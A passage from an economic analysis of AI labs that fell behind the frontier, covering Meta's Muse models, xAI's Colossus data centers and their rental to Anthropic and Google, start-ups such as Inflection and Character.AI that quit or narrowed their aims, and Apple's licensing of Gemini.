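
Artificial Analysis provided a better test two weeks later. Version 5 of its index gave 60 percent of its weight to evaluations with private questions or answers, which are harder to train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table compares scores before and after the change.

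| Model | Mid-October 2026 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 at most | −6 or more |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Wonder Full ranked behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and behind Gemini 4 Argon, which came sixth with a score of 50. But it led one of the nine evaluations, a test of reasoning about long professional documents.

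Tuning for public tests could explain Meta's fall, but version 5 also changed the subjects covered, adding a test of scientific research in which OpenAI and Anthropic led by a wide margin. The best open-weight model also fell further behind first place, from 3 points to 12, so the change hurt other trailing labs too. Whatever the cause, Meta was much further behind on the new test than the two-point gap in mid-October had suggested.

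Meta's gap with the leading models widened again in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra but below Claude Fable 5.2. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Meta* still listed Muse Wonder at 44. Muse Wonder was therefore at least 18 points behind first place, and Wonder Full at least 12.

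Muse Wonder is also expensive for its quality. It costs $6.95 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task. Meta is more competitive with small models. Its Muse Ember, released on November 9, costs 14 cents per task and matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Cheap models suit a company that wants to serve billions of people, so Meta can gain much from its research without leading other labs.

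### From open to closed models

Muse Spark was the first Meta model in this line that outsiders couldn't download. VentureBeat noted that the new family left the future of Llama unclear. In mid-October 2026, Meta partly returned to its old policy by releasing Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave its size as 816 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with 42 billion active at a time.

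PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identified the open-weight model as the version from August, which Meta had since replaced twice. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, and Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

In the one-step model of Aghion and colleagues, faster free copying makes a lead worth less. A lab that plans to spend heavily in order to lead therefore has another good reason to keep its best model to itself. It loses less by giving away an older model, particularly if customers switch to newer models as quickly as they do on OpenRouter.

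### What closed the gap

By September 2026, Meta had halved its gap to the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Over the same period, Meta changed its staff, training process and computing capacity, and knowledge spread throughout the industry.

Computing power alone can't explain the recovery. Meta had spent $39 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and still produced Llama 4, so its problem was at least partly how it used its machines. Prometheus wasn't due to open until 2026, so Meta probably trained most of Muse Spark elsewhere. Additional computing power may have mattered more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus and built on larger base models.

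Shared knowledge probably explains much of the early progress. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that SpaceX's AI business, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within ten points of first place since early June. These labs had different managers and very different budgets, so a common cause is more likely than four separate successes. In September, three Chinese labs with far less computing capacity than Meta matched or slightly exceeded its score on Epoch's index.

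After Prometheus opened, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still led Meta's most widely available model, Muse Wonder, by 46 points to 44 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Meta's spending therefore didn't give it a clear advantage over much poorer labs, although it may have helped Meta recover faster from a worse starting point.

Knowledge helps a lab only if it has people who can use it. DeepSeek had already published a method for training reasoning models by the time Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's problem can't have been only that other labs kept their methods secret. Meta's new researchers may have brought unpublished methods, or the judgment to choose among published ones.

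The effect of the new staff is nearly impossible to separate from that of the new training process. Meta dates its "ground-up overhaul" to August 2025, just after most of the hiring, and the new hires helped carry it out. With another year and more chips, the old team might also have produced a decent reasoning model by April 2026. Meta made all of these changes within a few months, and separating their effects would require comparing Meta with similar labs that had made only one of them.

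The case is more informative about Meta's motives. Escalation of commitment fits poorly, because a company trying to justify past spending would have kept Llama and its managers, and Meta gave up both. The cheaper catch-up explanation fits better, because Meta bought access to people and data soon after the failure. That explanation also predicts that spending will slow near the frontier, but on October 21, nine days after releasing a model that seemed to be two points from the top, Meta raised the lower end of its budget for the year.

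## xAI and the Colossus data centers

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI, which he had helped to start, was more than seven years old by then, and Anthropic was about two. When Google and Meta fell behind, they already had large research groups, data centers and profitable businesses. xAI had none of these and relied on buying computing power faster than anyone else. By the middle of 2025 it had caught up with the best labs. A year later it was about six months behind and was renting much of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

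### How xAI built Colossus

xAI put its first large data center, Colossus, in a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Starting with an existing building saved much of the usual construction time. xAI filled it with one large order of Nvidia chips, 100,000 of the H100 model, so its engineers could repeat a single design many times.

Musk says the work took 122 days, and IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) repeats the figure. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) dates the launch to August 2024, so the work would have started around the beginning of May. Memphis business leaders announced the project in early June, so the figure is believable. It covers the time xAI took to convert and equip a building, but not the permanent connection to the electricity grid, which took much longer.

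An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI couldn't get enough power from the grid in time, so it brought in temporary gas turbines. It also installed Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that can smooth sudden swings in power demand during training. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts 119 Megapacks at the site, enough to supply about 120 megawatts.

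The turbines led to a dispute over air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the site is near mostly Black neighborhoods in southwest Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that xAI was running turbines without the air permits it needed, while xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In June 2025 the law center gave notice on behalf of the NAACP that it intended to sue. The county health department approved 15 turbines the following month. Cleanview reports that aerial photos showed 35 on the site at the peak.

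Air tests that the city commissioned found no dangerous levels of pollutants, but the law center objected that the tests hadn't measured ozone, a main ingredient of smog. xAI has removed many of the turbines since the grid connection opened. The turbines gave xAI months of computing that it would otherwise have had to wait for, but they also exposed people living nearby to pollution.

xAI built its second site, Colossus 2, in Memphis too, but put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that the company may have wanted faster approval.

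### Capacity by date

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, publishes combined capacity figures for all its sites. Space Daily took these figures from SpaceX's second-quarter report. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Colossus 2 alone, largely from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

| Date | SpaceX's figure for all sites | Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 gigawatts | – |
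| Early 2026 | 1 gigawatt by March | Cooling for 0.35 gigawatts |
| June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts | At least 0.83 gigawatts |
| August 2026 | – | 0.95 gigawatts |
| End of 2026 | More than 2 gigawatts (expected) | – |
| Early 2027 | – | 1.53 gigawatts (projected) |

Musk announced early in 2026 that Colossus 2 alone had reached a gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* contrasted this with Epoch AI's finding that the site had enough cooling for only about a third of that. By June the site had nearly reached a gigawatt. Epoch's *Satellite Explorer* estimated at least 830 megawatts for the servers, and checked this against cooling for about 850 megawatts and a power supply of about 900. Colossus 1 adds more than 300 megawatts, for a total of at least 1.1 gigawatts. SpaceX's figure of 1.4 gigawatts is a nameplate capacity, the most its equipment is designed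 to use, so some difference is normal.

In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used more power, but Nvidia's newest chips do more computing per watt than the Amazon chips there.

Musk expected much faster growth. In IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026), he listed 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2 as of September 25. He planned to add 660,000 more by the end of the year, starting with 220,000 the next week. Epoch still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on November 6, the same as in August. Either the first of the new chips came late or Epoch hadn't counted them yet.

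### Grok's position over time

| Model | Release | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on xAI's own tests |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Joint second on LM Arena |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First on LM Arena |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 on Epoch's capabilities index, level with OpenAI's o3 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | First on LM Arena for about a day, until Gemini 3 Pro |
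| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 156.2 on Epoch's index in September, 6.3 points behind |

LM Arena measures which answers people prefer, so Grok's first-place rankings there are weaker evidence than the Epoch scores. But xAI clearly reached the frontier, or very close to it, within two years of releasing its first model. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) claims that no other leading developer reported reaching frontier-level scientific reasoning so quickly. The comparison favors late entrants, who can start from methods that others spent years finding.

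xAI probably needed more than computing power to reach this position. Its founders included researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI who already knew how to train large models. Colossus let them train models at a scale few others could match, but GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 and probably took far less computation to train.

Grok then fell behind even as xAI's computing power grew. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best Grok model gained about 9 points on Epoch's index, while the frontier rose by more than 15. Lange (2026) reports in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Grok ranked fifth of seven major assistants in worldwide web visits in May, and that its share was shrinking.

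Part of the explanation is that an advantage in size doesn't last. Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. xAI kept building, but its rivals did too, and Microsoft, Meta, and Anthropic with Amazon each held the record for a time. A data center that set the record in August 2024 and never grew would have been a third the size of the largest by July 2025.

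xAI also seems to have used its machines poorly. Saleem, writing for the technology site Wccftech, says that it barely used its computing capacity and was leaving behind the mixture of chips at Colossus 1. A mixture makes training harder because thousands of chips have to work in step, and the slower ones hold up the rest. xAI gave up some of the benefit of its original, uniform order when it added newer models.

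xAI was losing the people who could have used the machines better. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within days of each other in February 2026, and by then half of the 12 founders had gone. Departures can result from falling behind as well as cause it, as at Google, so it's hard to say how much they contributed to xAI's lag.

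SpaceX tried to gain experience by acquiring Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, in a $60 billion deal completed in August 2026. According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI business had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. A month later he was more hopeful, writing that his company had been developing AI for only three years, compared with six to ten for its rivals, and that with strong momentum it could lead in about six months, or by late March 2027.

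The forecast resembles Musk's claim about Colossus 2, which came close to being true months after he made it. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May filing, in which the company said it was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but Grok 4.6 was still its best model on Epoch's index in September. For the forecast to come true, Musk would therefore have to gain about six months on rivals in six months, while they kept improving.

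### Renting computing power to rivals

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2. The agreement soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, and Google signed a similar contract in June. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, shows that Anthropic's contract had become much larger by October.

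| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Chips | About 325,000 | Not published | About 110,000 |
| Latest end | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Notice to leave | 90 days, after three months | 90 days, after January and March 2027 | 90 days, after December 2026 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | April and May 2027 | End of March 2027 |

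Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX, each with its own exit date. It could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion in total, and it expected to have the full capacity in December 2026. Google's contract set a delivery deadline of September 30. According to Particle News, if SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could leave or accept fewer chips for a lower fee. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, puts Google's actual payments at about $800 million a month, so Google may have accepted fewer chips.

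Rent quickly became SpaceX's main source of AI revenue. The AI segment's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to SpaceX's filings. One customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid about $5 billion in the third quarter, equal to about two thirds of the segment's revenue. The segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter but probably made a profit in the third. Gerut reports that SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from its connectivity business. The other $0.4 billion must have come from the AI and rocket businesses combined, and the rocket business was losing money earlier in the year.

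Lange reports that Musk expected "maybe 10% of our compute to be used for grok training". A tenth of 1.4 gigawatts is 140 megawatts, about what the first 100,000 chips at Colossus needed. The newer chips do more computation per watt, so SpaceX could still be training Grok with more computing power than xAI had in 2024. Serving Grok's users takes additional capacity.

### Racing, retreating or hedging

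SpaceX hasn't stopped trying to build a leading model. It bought Cursor and launched Grok Bot, which had 800,000 paid weekly users by November. In *Grok Bot is growing fast*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Musk as calling its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. Ehsan reports that SpaceX closed its AI companions project in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI workers, to Grok's main abilities. Google and Meta also cut side projects when they were trying to catch up, so the cuts alone don't suggest a retreat.

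According to Ehsan's summary of a November 23 New York Times report, Musk thought renting out chips (GPUs) was more profitable than using them for SpaceX's own products, because those products were behind. In August he briefly renamed an engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". According to IT之家, he also made some engineers justify their chip use every week and warned that anyone who wasted chips could lose their job.

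This is unusually direct evidence for the discouragement prediction. Musk said that being behind was the reason to move chips out of the race, whereas we can only infer Google's and Meta's motives from their budgets. His messages may have been meant to pressure his engineers, but the contracts are consistent with what he wrote. If Grok had been as good as Claude, a chip running Grok could have earned more, and SpaceX would probably have kept more of its chips for itself.

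Capital expenditure figures do not show this effect. SpaceX's spending on data centers rose during 2026, and in November it announced another $74 billion of data centers in Arizona and Texas. A larger budget is no longer good evidence that xAI is racing harder, because SpaceX can use a new data center for Anthropic's work as easily as for its own.

The contracts also conflict with Musk's timetable for Grok. He wrote in May that the short notice period in Anthropic's contract "was our request, not Anthropic's", which suggests that SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back. Under the June terms, it could have done so by early November. Under the October terms, it can't do so before April 2027, after the six months in which Musk hoped to take the lead. SpaceX probably wouldn't have agreed to this delay if it had expected to need every chip to win, though Musk could still succeed with the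 capacity he kept and the chips SpaceX was adding.

There is little sign that SpaceX planned the rentals from the start. xAI built Colossus to train Grok and had been running it for almost two years before Anthropic started renting it. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", which sounds more like a way to use idle machines than a long-standing plan. The timing also helped SpaceX sell its shares in June. Fortune (2026) calculated that the two original contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025.

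Renting may have begun as a way to use spare capacity, but it has become a business that doesn't depend on Grok. SpaceX still uses a minority of its chips to compete with other AI labs, but it has partly retreated by renting out many of the rest. The original contracts with Anthropic and Google cover 435,000 chips, more than half of the 780,000 that Musk listed in September. Anthropic later added capacity, which would be about 220,000 chips if it pays the same rate as Google. The two customers would then use a little under half of the 1.44 million chips that Musk planned to have by the end of the year, or more than half if Anthropic pays less per chip.

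### What the rentals show about salvage value

SpaceX may recover the cost of its chips within a year, whereas RCA recovered only a fraction of what it had invested in computers when it sold the business in 1971. Google's contract price is about $8,400 per chip each month. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $65,000 for each of the 550,000 chips that Musk listed there. At Google's price, revenue would cover the cost of a chip and its share of the building in about eight months, not counting electricity and other running costs.

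This supports SpaceX's claim that new equipment pays for itself in less than a year. Even if Google left at the first opportunity, six months of full payments would cover about three quarters of the cost. Anthropic's original rate was much lower, about $3,800 per chip, probably because so many of its chips were older.

High rents make it safer for a trailing lab to buy chips, but they also make training more expensive. If SpaceX trains Grok for three months on 100,000 chips that it could rent out at Google's price, it gives up about $2.5 billion in rent. A high salvage value can therefore encourage a company to buy more chips but use fewer of them in the race. Race models that treat research spending as a single number leave out this effect, because in them a firm that buys more equipment also tries harder.

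Renting to a rival has another drawback that the models leave out. Anthropic uses the chips to improve its service and earn money for its next AI models. The deal therefore pays for SpaceX's data centers but also helps the leader stay ahead. SpaceX might have had little choice, because the labs that can pay the most for chips are often the ones with the best models. If SpaceX had refused, Anthropic might have found much of the capacity elsewhere, though more slowly.

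The rents may not last, because Google and Anthropic both rented from SpaceX when they were short of capacity. The Next Web reports that Google called its contract "bridge capacity" for surging demand. Anthropic is also arranging its own supply, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, points to its July agreement with the chip maker AMD for up to two gigawatts, the first of which should arrive in the first half of 2027. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". That was probably true in June, when chips were scarce, but finding new customers would be harder if several large labs finished their own data centers at the same time.

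However, Anthropic probably can't leave SpaceX quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned spending on computing is conditional or cancelable, and that Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. Anthropic can give SpaceX notice months before much of that capacity arrives. It will therefore probably keep paying SpaceX for a while after it gains the right to stop, unless its growth slows.

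## AI firms that stopped, narrowed their aims or bought from rivals

Google, Meta and xAI are famous partly because they kept spending after they fell behind. Firms that gave up got less attention, and a test that leaves them out will make the prediction that trailing labs would give up look less accurate than it is. This is selection bias, because whether a firm kept spending affects whether the test includes it. A fairer test also includes start-ups that left the race, firms that narrowed their aims, and large companies that bought AI models from the leaders.

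### Start-ups that sold their teams

Inflection AI, founded in 2022, built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. That November, the company said in *Inflection-2* that it looked forward to training even larger models on a cluster of 22,000 chips. Four months later, it announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start a consumer AI division at Microsoft. Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's 70 employees and agreed to pay $650 million, largely to license its software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

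Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was capable but had few users. In its decision on the deal, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found Pi's general abilities broadly comparable to those of many rivals. But Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots in British web visits in February 2024, with at most 5 percent of the total, while ChatGPT had 60 to 70 percent. Microsoft told the regulator that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development. Regulators worry less about the purchase of a weak competitor, so Microsoft had a reason to make Inflection look weak, but the web visits support its argument.

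What was left of Inflection turned to business customers and cut costs. Its technology chief explained in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (Mittal, 2025) that chips were its largest expense, so it removed Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. Many loyal users moved to Pi's own apps and found that they could talk to it instead of typing, which kept costs higher than planned. Job applicants wanted to know how many chips the company had before they would accept an offer. The new chief executive, Sean White, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Inflection still trained models but wouldn't join a race for systems with 500,000 chips.

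Adept, which built software agents, raised $350 million in March 2023 at a valuation of at least $1 billion, PYMNTS reported. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders left for Amazon. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required "significant attention on fundraising", GeekWire reported. The remaining company stopped developing models, according to *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024). In February 2026 Luan announced that he was leaving Amazon, the fourth of the five co-founders to do so by GeekWire's count.

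Character.AI, whose users chat with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, had raised $193 million, according to Tech Monitor. In August 2024 it made the $2.7 billion deal that took Noam Shazeer back to Google, along with his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers. On the day of the deal, the company said it was relying less on its own models because more models were available from other firms (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two months later its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive". The two reasons are compatible, because a lab has less to gain from training an expensive model when it can use another firm's cheaply.

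Capital Brief reported that Character.AI still had 20 million monthly users and enough money for 18 months. According to EM360Tech, Perella also described a split between employees who wanted to train the most advanced models and others who cared more about the product. The second group won, but a year after the deal, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that the company's managers were discussing a sale or a new round of funding.

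A start-up can get money for its team, but only by leaving the race. xAI could rent out some of its chips and keep training Grok on the rest, whereas Inflection had to give up the people it needed to build its next model. Knowledge of how to train models also goes out of date quickly, so a start-up that expects to lose does better to sell early. Google paid about 14 times the total Character.AI had raised, which would have made quitting attractive even to a lab with a fair chance of success.

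The buyers in all three deals were larger companies trying to improve their own models. The three firms stopped competing, but many of their researchers kept developing models for richer employers.

### Discouragement or a shortage of money

In the race models, a trailing firm stops because further spending isn't worth it. These start-ups gave a different reason, that money was hard to raise. But investors also consider whether further spending is worth it, and money can be hard to raise because they have decided it isn't.

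The timing suggests that it partly was. News of Character.AI's retreat came on the same day in October 2024 that OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6 billion, so investors had money for the leader. Lazzaro also reports that Sam Altman asked investors not to back rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. In race models, a leader can't cut off a follower's funding in this way.

Investors still funded some trailing labs. xAI closed two large funding rounds in 2024. Anthropic had spent much of 2023 behind GPT-4 and had no older business to fund it, but it attracted large investments from Amazon and Google. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were discouraged in the models' sense, but being behind didn't by itself stop a start-up from raising money.

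### Firms that chose a smaller field

Other start-ups stayed in business but stopped trying to build the largest models or compete in every field. Aleph Alpha, a German lab, announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, though much of it reportedly consisted of grants and promised orders. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI.

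Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised about $100 million in 2022. It ran short of money, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralized AI. New investors rescued the company that June, and it has since concentrated on tools for making images, video and sound.

In China, 01.AI reached a valuation of more than $1 billion in 2023, the year Kai-Fu Lee founded it. In early 2025 Lee said it would stop training the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Baichuan raised about $690 million in 2024. By 2025 its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, thought it was trying to do too much, and it narrowed its work to medicine.

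These firms gave up on the main prize and pursued a smaller one, which is consistent with the explanation based on several prizes. They also spent less on frontier AI after falling behind, which matches the discouragement prediction.

### Trailing labs that stayed in with little money

DeepSeek and Moonshot faced the same American restrictions on chip exports as 01.AI and Baichuan, but they kept building large general models. DeepSeek started with money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Moonshot raised about $1 billion from Alibaba and other investors in early 2024. Meta spent about that much on capital expenditure every three days in the third quarter of 2026, yet both labs did at least as well as Meta on Epoch AI's index in September 2026.

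Public tests may make these labs' models look better than they are. In results Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a private test of programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Ergo beat Kimi on the private test with 65.4, so Amazon may have designed that test around Ergo's strengths. But Ergo also beat Opus on DeepSWE and then trailed it by about 20 points on the private test.

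Even so, a lab with a small budget can stay much closer to the frontier than the start-ups that quit seem to have expected. The lower cost of catching up explains this better than the harm that falling behind would do to an existing business, because neither Chinese lab had a large older business to protect.

### Large companies that bought from the leaders

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and uses its models in many products. It told the Competition and Markets Authority that it wasn't interested in Pi, because it already had its own chatbot. Suleyman's division released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, in August 2025. Microsoft was building its own models slowly while spending heavily on data centers, which it could use for either OpenAI's models or Suleyman's.

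Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and was also developing its own Nova models. Fortune (2025) described the Nova effort as part of a scramble after ChatGPT and reported that former managers of the Alexa voice assistant held almost all the leading positions. Nova's head, Rohit Prasad, left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis, from Amazon's cloud business, took over model development.

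On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an AI model that anyone can download. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison, though Ergo was faster and about 10 percent cheaper per task on Amazon's private programming test. Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium3SR chip system. Amazon can profit from a free model if customers run it on Amazon's computers, so it has less need for a leading model than a company that sells only models.

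Apple promised a much more capable version of Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. In 2026 it turned to Google's Gemini for the new Siri, a move that Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* described as part of a slower, more cautious approach to AI. Apple's capital expenditure was $12.72 billion in the year to September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). That was less than a fifth of Meta's in 2025. Apple also spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares in the year to September, so it could have afforded far more capital expenditure.

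Apple kept investing in AI. In November, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the research was raising the company's quarterly operating costs by up to 13 percent, to $20.8 billion. Apple has to pay for the servers that answer Siri's 2.5 billion daily requests, regardless of who built the model.

### The cases side by side

| Firm | Cash | Older business at risk | Founder control | Outcome |
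|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large profits | Search advertising | Yes, through extra votes | Merged its labs and kept spending |
| Meta | Large profits | Social media advertising, less directly | Yes, through extra votes | New lab, staff and data centers |
| xAI | Investors, then SpaceX | None | Yes | Built Colossus; now rents out much of its computing |
| Apple | Large profits | Phones, if another device replaces them | No | Licensed Gemini in 2026 |
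| Microsoft | Large profits | Office software and search | No | Uses OpenAI's models; builds its own |
| Amazon | Large profits | Online shopping and cloud computing | No | Sells leaders' models; released Ergo in December 2026 |
| Inflection | $1.3 billion raised in 2023 | None | Founder-led | Lost most of its team in March 2024; turned to businesses |
| Adept | $350 million raised in 2023 | None | Founder-led | Lost its leaders in June 2024; stopped building models |
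| Character.AI | $193 million raised | None | Founder-led | Gave up large models in 2024; kept its chatbots |
| Aleph Alpha | Over $500 million announced | None | Founder-led | Turned to business and government software in 2024 |
| Stability AI | About $100 million raised in 2022 | None | Founder-led until 2024 | Narrowed to media tools |
| 01.AI | Valued above $1 billion in 2023 | None | Founder-led | Stopped training the largest models in 2025 |
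| Baichuan | About $690 million raised in 2024 | None | Founder-led | Narrowed to medicine in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | None of any size | Yes | Still in the race, about six months behind in September 2026 |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion raised in early 2024 | None | Founder-led | Still in the race, about four months behind in September 2026 |

Seven of the nine start-ups listed below Amazon in the table stopped or narrowed their aims. This doesn't show how often start-ups do so, because most of them were included for that reason. Adding Anthropic, Mistral and Z.ai, which kept building general models, would change the count to seven of twelve.

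Anthropic was once a trailing start-up, but it caught up, so it no longer appears on lists of trailing labs. A list made today leaves out labs that persisted and caught up, as well as those that disappeared early.

The clearest difference between the firms that kept spending heavily and the start-ups that quit is access to money. Founders also led the start-ups that quit, so founder control doesn't distinguish the two groups. A founder's wish to win can raise spending only if someone will pay for it. A firm can also spend heavily without an older business at risk, as xAI did.

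### Apple and the losing penalty

Apple had as much money as any of these companies, so money alone doesn't make a trailing firm spend more to catch up. Founder control doesn't fully explain the difference either. Founders control Google, Meta and xAI but not Apple, Microsoft or Amazon, yet Microsoft and Amazon spent many times as much as Apple on data centers. They could rent those data centers to customers, while Apple has no comparable cloud business.

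Apple may also have had less to lose. A chatbot can replace a Google search, but people still need a device to use the chatbot. A better model from any lab makes an iPhone more useful if the model is available on it. Apple would be in more danger if people started using an AI company's device instead of a phone.

Apple could also avoid much of the loss by buying an AI model, an option that economic models of races leave out. In the one-step model of Aghion and colleagues, a trailing firm that loses 1 per unit of time makes an effort of 1.19, compared with 0.90 for a firm level with its rival. If the trailing firm can escape that loss by licensing a rival's technology for a fee of 0.1, its effort falls to 0.74, below that of a level firm, and its research spending falls by about 60 percent. A penalty for losing therefore leads to escalation only if the firm can't pay someone else to remove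 it.

A license reduces the trailing firm's reason to build its own model only if the price stays low. If the supplier could raise the fee to 1, the firm would have as much reason to build as it had without a license. Olson (2026) warned in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that the deal would give Google leverage over Apple. That leverage is limited while several labs have good models, because Apple could switch to another supplier. It would grow if one lab pulled far ahead or if Apple lost the ability to build its own models.

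Google also needs Apple, which it paid about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, according to court records. By comparison, Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year to license Gemini. Apple could lose some of the search money if people ask chatbots instead. But building the best model wouldn't by itself bring that money back, so this particular loss gives Apple little reason to try to build one.

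## What trailing firms said they stood to lose

Apple could buy a rival's AI model because better chatbots did little to hurt iPhone sales. Executives at Google and Meta thought their companies were in more danger. When analysts and journalists asked about their large budgets, they said spending too little was the bigger risk. They were vaguer about whether they feared losing an existing business or missing a new one.

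### The risk of spending too little

In July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Google's managers whether the industry would soon have too many data centers. Sundar Pichai replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure had almost doubled in a year, from $6.9 billion to $13 billion, NZ Herald reported.

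Pichai said that AI would improve Search, YouTube and the cloud business all at once, and that Google could find other uses for any data centers it didn't need. Reusing them would limit the cost of building too many, but that doesn't show that building too few would be expensive. Pichai said that failing to invest enough to be at the front had "much more significant downsides", but he didn't name any.

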